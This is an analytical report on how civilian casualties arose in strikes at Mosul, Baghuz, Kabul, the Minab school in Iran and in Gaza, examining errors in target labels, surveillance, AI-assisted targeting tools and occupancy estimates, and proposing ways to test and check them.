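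Hawija is a weak precedent for Mosul, because anyone who bombs a bomb factory should expect explosives, and there is much less reason to expect them at a snipers' position. But by Isler's own account, Islamic State was planting bombs and parking car bombs around the district to stop the Iraqi advance. It was foreseeable that *some* house nearby would hold a large store of explosives, though probably not that this one did.

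The risk of a second explosion can be measured even if nobody can predict which strike will cause one. This strike was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements the coalition carried out that day in support of the Iraqi troops. Counting how many strikes set off a second explosion during several weeks of similar fighting would have given approvers a rough rate.

### Baghuz, March 2019

Much less is public about the strikes at Baghuz in eastern Syria. Islamic State fighters had counterattacked, and the Syrian Democratic Forces, a US partner, asked for air support. The American ground force commander who approved the strikes repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas. But according to U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), civilians were within the blast radius.

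General Michael Garrett, who led that review, examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. He found that the commander had acted reasonably but had relied on data that was "not fully accurate". The public summary doesn't identify the data. Garrett recommended improvements to command systems and to commanders' awareness of the situation. This suggests, but does not establish, that better information existed and did not reach the commander.

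The size of the error is also in dispute. Arab News reported that the Pentagon counted 52 combatants, one of them a child, and four civilians, and that the New York Times had cited an initial assessment of about 70 possible civilian deaths. The difference depends partly on who counts as a combatant. CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns for civilians in conflict, objected that the summary gave no standard for deciding who was a combatant and did not say whether investigators had consulted survivors or witnesses. An evaluator therefore knows that "no civilians" was wrong, but not whether the correct number was closer to four or to 70.

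Repeated confirmations that an area is clear are reassuring only if they rest on different evidence. If five people watch the same video feed, they all miss whatever is outside the frame. Each person who reports an area clear could be required to state which sensor they used, when they last looked and what they could not see. Investigators could then trace the confirmations back and count how many were independent.

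### Kabul, August 2021

In Kabul, the strike team had eight hours of surveillance but was wrong about both the target and the bystanders. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the events after the bombing in a briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

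In 36 hours, staff had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that they associated with ISIS-K, the Islamic State branch in Afghanistan. They watched the compound with as many as six drones that morning and followed the car all day. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a Hellfire missile hit it two minutes later.

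The strike team had reported two adult men at the scene and believed the area was clear of civilians. The driver was Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people for an independent investigation into civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet on it, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), lists two inaccurate assessments, one of the threat from the car and one of who was in the target area.

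According to Janes, Said thought the error probably lay in linking the original intelligence to a particular house and car, not in the intelligence itself. The suspect compound seems to have been a real lead, since militants fired rockets from it the next day. In CNA's terms, the strike began with a misassociation, which misperceptions then reinforced. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the team thought a laptop bag matched the earlier airport attack and mistook water containers for explosives. In an interview quoted by Airwars, one official told investigators that the way the men "carefully" and "gingerly" loaded the car had counted against them.

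McKenzie stressed that this strike was not rushed, but longer surveillance helps only if it captures behavior that would differ between a bomber and an aid worker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomber would load a car carefully 90 percent of the time, and an ordinary driver with heavy containers 60 percent of the time. Seeing careful loading then multiplies the odds that the driver is a bomber by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Five such clues, if independent, would multiply the odds by about 7.6, raising a 1 percent probability to about 7 percent. Clues from a single day's errands are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller. The stop at the suspect compound justified starting well above 1 percent, but the clues that followed should have added much less confidence than they did.

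The simplest check on the identification was to find out what was at the places the car visited. One was the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that analysts record visits to suspected enemy locations but have no similar process for recording visits to places that would suggest someone is harmless. Said recommended a red team for such strikes, someone in the room whose job is to argue for the innocent explanation. Knowing about the aid office would have made a red team's argument much stronger.

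According to Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said found that better communication might have raised more doubts but may not have prevented the strike. US forces made the same kind of error in Syria in May 2023, when they killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a civilian, instead of an al-Qaeda target. CENTCOM acknowledged that they had misidentified the target.

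The failure to see the children was a separate error. Drone video showed a child in the compound about two minutes before launch, but Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Trees and an overhang blocked part of the view. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes the inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video also contributed.

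A similar mistake had happened in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, when US forces saw a man dragging what they took for an "unknown heavy object" and struck the building. When reviewers watched the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, they saw that the object was a small person, whom Airwars describes as a child. Better screens or more attentive viewers might have revealed the children in Ramadi and Kabul, because they were in the footage, but the families in Mosul never appeared in the footage there, according to the public account.

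The Kabul strike also shows why a team that has just carried out a strike shouldn't be the only one to judge whether its estimate was right. Officials at first took the fireball, which was much bigger than a Hellfire should have produced, as proof that the car had carried explosives. The later explanation was a propane tank. Senior officers kept defending the strike for days, although the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that analysts believed within three hours that it had killed three children.

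### What CNA's proposed AI functions would catch

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four AI functions as starting points. The only trials they cite of these functions for protecting civilians are Australian field experiments on recognising protected symbols. They also apply their ideas to the Kabul strike, but choosing a remedy after learning what went wrong is a much easier test than using it during a strike.

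**Alerts for transient civilians.** Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which hides anyone approaching from the side. In Afghanistan, forces learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. Software could monitor the surroundings continuously and warn of new arrivals, using the kind of object detection developed for Project Maven. This might have helped in Kabul if the detector could recognise a partly hidden child and warn early enough. It would not have helped the people already inside the house in Mosul or corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber.

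**Alerts for changes since the estimate.** Software compares the imagery behind the estimate with newer imagery and flags differences, such as extra vehicles beside a building. This addresses outdated estimates, a problem for which Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process or tool. But the comparison takes the old estimate as its baseline. If the analyst misjudged the building originally, as with the school at Minab, an unchanged image could make the mistaken estimate seem more reliable. People can also move in without any visible change outside.

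**Misassociation alerts** would warn that the car now on the screen isn't the one the crew started with. Such mix-ups are a real problem, but by McKenzie's account there wasn't one in Kabul. The team chose Ahmadi's car at the suspect compound and followed it all day. A tracker working perfectly would have raised no alert, and the team might have taken the lack of an alert as more evidence that they had the right man.

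Symbol-recognition software would alert the operator when it detected a red cross, a red crescent or another protective sign. Operators miss these signs partly because infrared sensors make colours hard to tell apart. The software could prevent an attack on a marked hospital, but not on an unmarked clinic or a private house. It might also miss a worn sign. As Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge, a symbol does not prove that a site still has legal protection, so someone has to decide how to respond to the alert.

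None of the four would detect hidden explosives. Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest building up a civilian pattern of life, which could have recorded that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid office. Of all their ideas, this one bears most directly on misidentification. But it needs accurate information about civilian sites, and CNA describes the civilian environment as "a blind spot for targeting". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an existing Palantir tool that deals with part of the problem. It makes operators check chosen data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a target, so its value depends on what those sources contain.

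False alarms could undo much of the benefit. In a busy city, a detector that reacts to every passer-by would go off before almost every strike, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. Tests therefore have to count false alarms as well as missed civilians, and measure how much time each warning leaves to abort the strike.

A system can also pass one test and fail the next, so the errors need separate tests.

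| Error | Example | Test it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians look or behave like fighters | Kabul: water containers taken for explosives | Give analysts and software a mix of hostile and innocent recorded cases without the answers; count wrong identifications |
| Staff attach good intelligence to the wrong person, car or building | Kabul: the wrong white Corolla | Replay cases with known swaps and wrong starting points; count missed errors and false alarms |
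| Civilians are present but out of sight | Mosul: families on the lower floors | Compare reports of "no civilians observed" with later interviews or counts at the same buildings |
| Civilians are visible but nobody notices | Kabul and Ramadi: children in the video | Replay footage at its original quality and speed; score it against a slow, careful review |
| Civilians arrive after the estimate | Someone walks into view just before impact | Use footage with known arrivals; measure detections, false alarms and the time left to abort |
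| Confirmations share the same weak evidence | Possibly Baghuz: repeated reports of no civilians | Trace each report to its sensor and time; count the independent sources |
| The weapon misses | A guidance failure | Compare impact points with the allowance in the hazard radius, and record malfunctions |
| The weapon hits but does more damage than predicted | Debris injures people next door | Compare predictions with instrumented weapons tests and inspections of real strike sites |
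| The strike sets off other explosives | Mosul and Hawija | Record how often this happens by type of target and area; compare the rate with the warnings approvers received |

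## Checking records of what a building is: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US forces struck a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, apparently because an official database still listed the building as part of a naval base. This misidentification went back more than ten years, unlike the one in Kabul, which arose from a single day's surveillance.

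### From naval base to school

The base belongs to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and was a lawful target. Satellite images from 2013 show the future school still inside the compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016 a fence separated the two. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies a play area on Google Earth by 2017. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story, reports that the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field on it, and the walls were now blue and pink.

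Reuters (2026) found archived copies of the school's public website, which place the school next to the Guard compound. Yet the "target coding" that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed to Central Command still labelled the building as military. Officers there used this coding to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

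The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, and that the people developing targets never learned of it.

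The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the play area was already there and the fence was at least two years old. A reasonably sharp picture would have shown a school, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. The label was probably older than the picture, and anyone who looked at the picture may have seen what the label led them to expect.

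### The strike and the death toll

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Munitions then hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. Just Security reports that three missiles struck in rapid succession, sometime between about 10:00 and 10:45. The Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school itself.

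The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars, whose researchers spent months going through open sources. The Associated Press reports that they identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people in total and injured another 95 to 111.

Iranian figures vary more. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, a figure repeated in Human Rights Watch's *Iran*. Sources disagree about whom a third figure, 168, includes. Associated Press gives it as state media's total, while The New Arab gives it as state media's count of children alone, with 14 teachers counted separately. The figure fits the Airwars range only if it is the total. The list of names is the best starting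 point for scoring an estimate because other researchers can check each entry, though it sets only a minimum.

No collateral damage estimate for the strike is public. If the analyst treated the building as purely military, the standard worksheet would have left out everyone inside it.

### Warnings and reviews before the strike

Some people apparently knew that the records were old. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for someone to verify the information again.

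These warnings seem to have concerned potential targets in Iran generally, not this school. That helps explain why they were bypassed but doesn't excuse it. If most of a target list carries the same warning, the warning does little to help a commander find the one building that has changed. An investigator would want to know how many of the first day's targets carried the warning and how many of those were rechecked.

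It is also uncertain whether the target was vetted, a step The Decoder describes as optional under US doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the official was describing normal practice, which is not evidence of what happened here.

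Reviewers should have checked the Minab target once more before the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes in Semafor that reviewers go over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something looks odd, they usually refer it to computer-vision software that compares satellite images in fine detail. Nobody has established whether they did so at Minab. Even if they did, the arrangement has a weakness, because the software compares the images only after a person becomes suspicious, and a reviewer who sees one image and a confident label has little reason to be suspicious.

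### What remains officially unconfirmed

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. In an NPR report, Michigan Public (2026) cites a US official who said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But as of September the military had not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

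A general from outside Central Command led the main investigation and submitted the findings in April. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages of the usual technical review, the battle damage assessment, within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Cohen's sources said that the two could have run in parallel, and that only a handful of officers had access to the information from the interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

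According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the school report to be published before 3 November. Accounts of the bypassed warnings, the unlinked tool and AI's role therefore still rely on unnamed officials and reporters' reconstructions.

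### How far AI was to blame

Albergotti wrote in March, before the investigators had submitted their findings. The sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists years ahead of a possible war. The sources' reasoning about the label is persuasive. The base was a fixed site, probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find targets that are moving or not yet known.

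*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests how the error could have persisted without any AI. Its author assumes that the compound had a single entry in the database, with one aimpoint on the building that later became the school, and that planners carried the entry from one version of a war plan to the next. This is informed guesswork, but it fits the known dates.

In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. It listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats the finding, but its headline goes well beyond it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) is more restrained and names outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting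 as contributing factors.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines do, because people can have made the error and then trusted software to catch it. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on whether people trusted the software too much, since they spoke later and were closer to the inquiry. But "overreliance" is vague. It could mean that staff assumed Maven had checked the label, that they dropped a manual comparison because the software was faster, or that the software produced more targets than anyone could review. Better labelling might fix the first problem but would not fix the third. The former officials in O'Connor who say that the systems largely worked as programmed may well be right too, because a program designed to display whatever label it receives would do so even if the label were wrong.

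Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have prevented it. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. That is a good reason to build a system that runs such searches, but it doesn't show that the system in use ran them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, whatever tools it has.

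### How an old label comes to look new

The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The DIA oversees it and is replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The Decoder reports that the move is years behind schedule, that Congress's Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. According to Harici, both MIDB and MARS indicated before the Minab strike that information needed updating before use.

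The no-strike list is a separate record with similar problems. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts then stopped the centre's work on updating it. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on the list. If it was missing, comparing the two records would have shown no conflict, and a hurried reader might have taken that as confirmation even though both were out of date.

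The date of an observation can get lost as a record is edited and copied between systems. Suppose an analyst enters a building as "naval facility" in 2012. In 2020 a colleague corrects a coordinate and saves the record, which now has a 2020 date. In 2026 targeting software imports only the name, position and type, and marks the building on a map with the same symbol as a radar station that a drone filmed the day before. A language model then writes in its summary of the file, "The site is a naval facility." Nobody has lied and no program has malfunctioned, but the approver sees a 14-year-old observation presented as current.

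The summary may make the problem worse if it draws on several files that all copied the 2012 entry, because one source can then look like several. Just Security warns that if Maven took in old DIA codes without a way to verify them, it may have "laundered" the error into the strike package.

### Checks on a label

The legal duty to take precautions already seems to call for such checks. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile that duty with striking a fixed site based on information years out of date, when unclassified satellite images showed that the site had changed.

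Every label needs a source and the date of the observation it is based on. A "last reviewed" date would have been of little use at Minab, where staff reviewed the building repeatedly without correcting the entry. Each record should also cover a single building rather than a whole compound, so the Minab entry should have been split in two when the fence went up.

A label also needs an expiry date. Suppose, for illustration, that every label is right when an analyst enters it and that 1 percent of buildings change their use each year. The probability that a label is still right after *t* years is then 0.99 to the power *t*, so about 10 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten years. The true rate surely varies by type, since a barracks or an office is more likely to become a school than a missile silo is. The Pentagon could measure it by rechecking a random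 sample of old records.

When a building's label expires, the system should restrict what users can do with it. The label could revert to "unverified", and the software could block the target from advancing until someone enters a new observation or a named officer overrides the block and gives a reason. The alerts before the Minab strike were apparently easier to bypass. A commander could still override every block, but investigators could see who made each decision.

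Comparing a recent image with an older one helps only if the older image is the one on which the analyst based the label. Software that compared a 2019 image of Minab with one from 2026 might have found almost nothing new at the school, because the conversion was over by 2017. If the image behind the label no longer exists, the analyst should classify the building from scratch, ideally without seeing the old label.

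Public sources take little effort to search. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could list a barracks as a kindergarten, so an anomaly should trigger a check rather than automatically remove the target. The search should also cover an area around the coordinates, because a map pin may be 50 metres off and a school's website may give only a street.

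The last check is to search for records that contradict the label, such as the 2019 note. A search of the official database would never have found that note, so the check also has to cover the unlinked tools, searching by location instead of target number. It should also report how many of the supporting records come from the same original observation.

### The Collateral Concern Check and the changes to Maven

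Before the war, Palantir had a tool for part of this, the Collateral Concern Check, which its engineers described to Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025. It requires an operator to search data sources within a set distance of a proposed target. The sources always include the global no-strike list. The customer decides what else to add, how wide to search and how many times to repeat the check during the targeting process. Palantir suggests adding phone-location data, social media posts and reports from aid groups, partly because the no-strike list can be out of date. A related application, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for signs of civilians in such material. The user confirms or rejects each finding before it goes into the check.

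No public account shows whether Central Command ran this check on the Minab compound. The school stood beside the base, so a search around almost any aimpoint there should have covered it. The search should have found the school if its sources included business listings or the 2019 note. But a search of only a no-strike list that lacked the school would have returned nothing, which is easy to misread as "no civilians here". A safer display would show which sources the software searched, how old each one was, and that it had found no matching record.

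Since the strike, Palantir has worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to make dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but no error rates for them are public.

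Maven still cannot correct the official database, the MIDB. That limit is defensible, because software that could rewrite target records might spread its own mistakes quickly. But it also means that a correction can fail to reach the database, as the 2019 note did. If Maven flags a school and an analyst agrees, the MIDB keeps the old label until somebody changes it, and anyone working directly from the MIDB will still see a base. Each confirmed flag should therefore open a correction request with a named owner and a deadline.

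### Testing a checker with mislabelled schools

A tester could measure how well such a system works by planting errors in a copy of the database. The tester would give old-looking military labels to several hundred schools whose use is certain, then mix them with genuine military sites. The people running the checker must not know which labels are false. The copy has to be completely separate from the live system, since a forgotten false label could get a school bombed.

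The sample should include hard cases: schools in former military buildings, schools that share a wall with a base, schools with no website, and a few military sites that used to be schools. Minab itself is now a poor test case because the developers changed the software with that strike in mind.

Suppose that the results were as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Planted or genuine site | Number | Flagged | Error rate |
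|---|---|---|---|
| Schools in ordinary buildings | 180 | 178 | 1% missed |
| Schools in former military buildings | 20 | 10 | 50% missed |
| Genuine military sites | 800 | 80 | 10% false alarms |

The checker misses 12 of 200 schools overall, or 6 percent, but it misses about half of those like the one in Minab. The tester should therefore report results for each group separately and include far more than 20 of the hard cases. Even if the checker missed none of the 200 schools, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

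In use, false alarms could also far outnumber correct flags. If 10 of the 1,000 sites on a real target list were mislabelled schools, then at the overall rates above the checker would catch about nine of them and also flag about 99 genuine military sites. Only about one flag in 12 would be a school, and analysts who had just dismissed ten false alarms in a row might dismiss a correct flag too.

Repeating the test with a different source removed each time would show which sources the checker depends on. If it misses many more schools without public maps, the result may not hold in a country where few schools appear on them. The tester can also track each planted school that the checker flags, to see whether a correction reaches the copy of the official database and how many days it takes.

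## Checking estimates of how many people are present

When a building's label is correct, analysts still have to estimate how many people are inside. They can look up a typical figure for that type of building, watch the building, count people in overhead images, or use phone signals and population registers. Each method becomes less reliable when war has driven people from their homes.

| Method | What it measures | Scale and delay | Whom it tends to miss |
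|---|---|---|---|
| Population density tables | Usual number of people per 1,000 square feet in each type of building | A country or region; as old as the censuses and surveys behind it | Displaced families, and people using a building in an unusual way |
| Direct observation | People whom soldiers or a drone crew see at a building | One building; current only while someone is watching | People who stay indoors or went in before the watch began |
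| Detection in overhead images | People visible at the instant of the image | A street or a district; seconds to days | Anyone under a roof or trees |
| Phone and registry data | Working phones, and residents listed before the war | A neighbourhood for phones, an address for registers; phone data can be nearly live, registers may be years old | People without a working phone, and unregistered arrivals |

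### Population density tables

The US military gets its density figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre. *A Bayesian Machine Learning Model for Estimating Building Occupancy from Open Source* (2016) describes how the laboratory estimates them. Monitoring buildings directly is expensive, so the researchers combine surveys, remote sensing and expert judgement to estimate the occupancy of more than 50 types of building. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from an initial estimate and adjusts it as data come in. It produces a range of plausible densities instead of a single figure.

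The formal estimate omits that range because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standard table has space for only one number in each cell. Suppose the plausible night density for the block of flats in the earlier example ran from two to nine people per 1,000 square feet, with four as the single figure. The worksheet gives 10 casualties, but the range would give 5 to 23. Passing the range on to the approver would be an easy improvement, since the researchers have already done the work.

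Estimates for houses and flats are harder to check. *Challenges In Modeling Residential Building Occupancy* (Woody, Urban and colleagues, 2022) explains that Oak Ridge derives residential densities from census data on household and dwelling size. For example, a household of five in a 1,000-square-foot home gives a density of five people per 1,000 square feet. The estimates include no measure of uncertainty because the researchers treat censuses and household surveys as the truth. But the censuses of Venezuela and Mali report average household size but not dwelling size, so the team had to find substitutes. North Korea reports both, but Woody and colleagues question the reliability of its figures. If the typical home in the example were really 700 square feet, the true density would be about seven people per 1,000 square feet, 43 percent higher than the estimate.

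Even an excellent census describes where people lived in peacetime. The table's maximum densities are cautious only while people use buildings as usual. It has four rows for homes and one for schools, but none for a displacement shelter. A school normally has many people by day and almost none at night. If 300 people are sleeping in the classrooms, the table's error will be largest at night, when its low estimate makes an attack look safest. An analyst can correct the figure only if someone finds out that the school is a shelter.

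### Counting the people who can be seen

Direct observation can reveal a shelter that no table would include, but it works best when people come and go. A crew that starts watching on Tuesday will not see a family that carried in mattresses on Monday and stays indoors until Thursday.

Software that detects people in overhead images also misses people who are indoors, and its test scores can fail to reflect this. Suppose 100 people are in a block, ten of them are outdoors when a drone takes a picture, and the software finds nine. It has found 90 percent of the people visible but only 9 percent of the people present. Developers usually score the software against the people human labellers can see in the same image, so they would report 90 percent, although the 9 percent figure matters more for a collateral damage estimate.

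An analyst could try to correct for this using the share of residents who are normally outdoors at that hour. If that share is about a tenth and the software detects nine of the ten people outdoors, the corrected estimate is about 100. But if shelling then starts and only two residents remain outdoors, the software will find about two people and the same correction will give roughly 20, although nobody has left. The share of people outdoors changes most in the conditions in which commanders order strikes.

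### The occupancy calculation in Gaza

The best public account of phone and registry data in use comes from Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news website, and its partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had largely automated its estimates of how many civilians were in a house. According to their intelligence sources, software worked out how many people had lived there before the war from the building's size and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of people thought to have left the neighbourhood:

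Estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (1 − share of the neighbourhood thought to have left)

If half of the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents counted as five. Some estimates were not whole numbers. In previous wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying who was in a house before a strike. The sources said the army now skipped this check to save time.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation published in December, gave more detail. The Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that phone masts received, then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Seventeen soldiers and officials said officers routinely used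 this method when they had nothing more accurate.

Officers sometimes had better evidence of how many people were present. Three described hacking a target's phone to listen to the people nearby. Officers also sometimes traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war they often lacked time for this, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant.

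In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake (Human Rights Watch, 2024). For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures, information about civilian movements and the number of attacks so far. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for. If officers used it to estimate occupancy, they started from figures that left out a decade of births and house moves.

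Phone signals add another source of error. If 60 percent of residents are still in a sector but only half of their phones have power and reception, phone use falls to 30 percent of its pre-war level. An estimate that doesn't correct for this misses half of the people who stayed. This was a serious risk in Gaza, where Israel had cut the power lines, the only power station had stopped working and bombing had damaged the phone network. Phones can also appear to be in a neighboring sector.

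The calculation compares phone use now with phone use before the war, so people without phones don't necessarily distort the estimate. Young children, for example, distort it only if families with children leave sooner than other people or find it harder to leave.

The calculation is worst at accounting for arrivals. When a family takes in 30 relatives, the calculation spreads the resulting increase in phones across every building in the sector. A house's estimate can exceed its pre-war population only if phone use across the whole sector rises above its pre-war level.

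On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military told the New York Times that it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen family members had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers said that dozens of relatives had since moved in, that 52 people were there when the bomb fell, and that at least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left. If 80 percent had gone, the calculation would have reduced the 16 prewar residents to about three. The estimate that officers used is not public. Tracing phones might not have helped, since reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier.

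Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told the New York Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, officers last checked on a money changer seven hours before an attack that missed him and killed two women. One of +972 Magazine's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the house with two other families inside.

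### Right in total, wrong for every building

Suppose the phone data are perfect, nobody has moved in, and 80 percent of the area's people have left. For ten buildings with 100 registered residents each, the calculation gives 20 people per building, or 200 in all. If eight of the buildings are empty and two are full, the total is right but the estimate for every building is wrong. It is 20 too high for each empty building and 80 too low for each full one.

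Families and neighbours tend to leave together, stay together or crowd into the same shelter. Three officers told Kingsley that the Israeli model ignored this clustering. If each resident had decided independently whether to leave, almost every building would have held between about 10 and 30 people, and 20 would have been a reasonable estimate for any of them.

Checking the estimated total for a sector does little to show whether the estimates for individual buildings are accurate. Population maps that divide a country into grid cells have the same limitation, because a cell's total can be right even when most of its people are in one school.

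The approval rules can make the averaging error more dangerous. From 7 October 2023, mid-ranking Israeli officers could approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. If an officer assumed that a strike would kill everyone inside, all ten buildings in the example would fall just within that limit. But two of the strikes would each kill 100 people. An accurate count would send those two cases to a more senior commander.

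The errors would cancel out over many strikes if officers picked buildings at random, but an officer who attacks a militant at home is choosing a building that somebody still lives in. In the example, a militant who is at home must be in one of the two full buildings, so the right estimate is 100. Real cases are less clear-cut, because some fighters stayed behind after their families had left. But a signal that the target is at home is still evidence that the household may not have gone, so the officer should raise the estimate. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the calculation made this adjustment.

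### Israel's reply and the later evidence

In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that its procedures require assessing the expected collateral damage individually for each target, using a variety of assessment methods and intelligence. It also said that commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on the results. The IDF did not mention the occupancy calculation in the statement. It also did not address the New York Times' questions about the model, although it said that its methods followed the law.

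The statement and the soldiers' accounts do not necessarily conflict. Adjusting the number of people registered at each house for the neighbourhood's departure rate produces a separate figure for each house, which could be called an individual assessment even though it uses no current information about that house.

There is strong evidence that the calculation existed and was used regularly. Two news organisations described it similarly. Some of their anonymous sources may have been the same people, but the data on the evacuation website did not come from those interviews. It is less certain how many strikes relied on the calculation alone.

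There is also good evidence that people in the US and Israeli militaries doubted the model's accuracy. Two senior American officials told the New York Times that US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about this, starting in November 2023. Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks.

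The practice apparently continued despite those warnings. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb* (2025) cites two intelligence sources who said the army was still using the calculation that May. Officers marked an area "green" when they believed between 0 and 20 percent of its population remained. One source said the entire part of Khan Younis they were working in was green, although many people had plainly not left. In such an area, a house with ten pre-war residents could appear in the system as having two.

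In late May, a strike in Khan Younis killed nine of the ten children of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, and fatally injured her husband. The army said that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. +972 Magazine also reports that a strike on a school killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were present. The magazine asked the military for comment but published the article without a reply.

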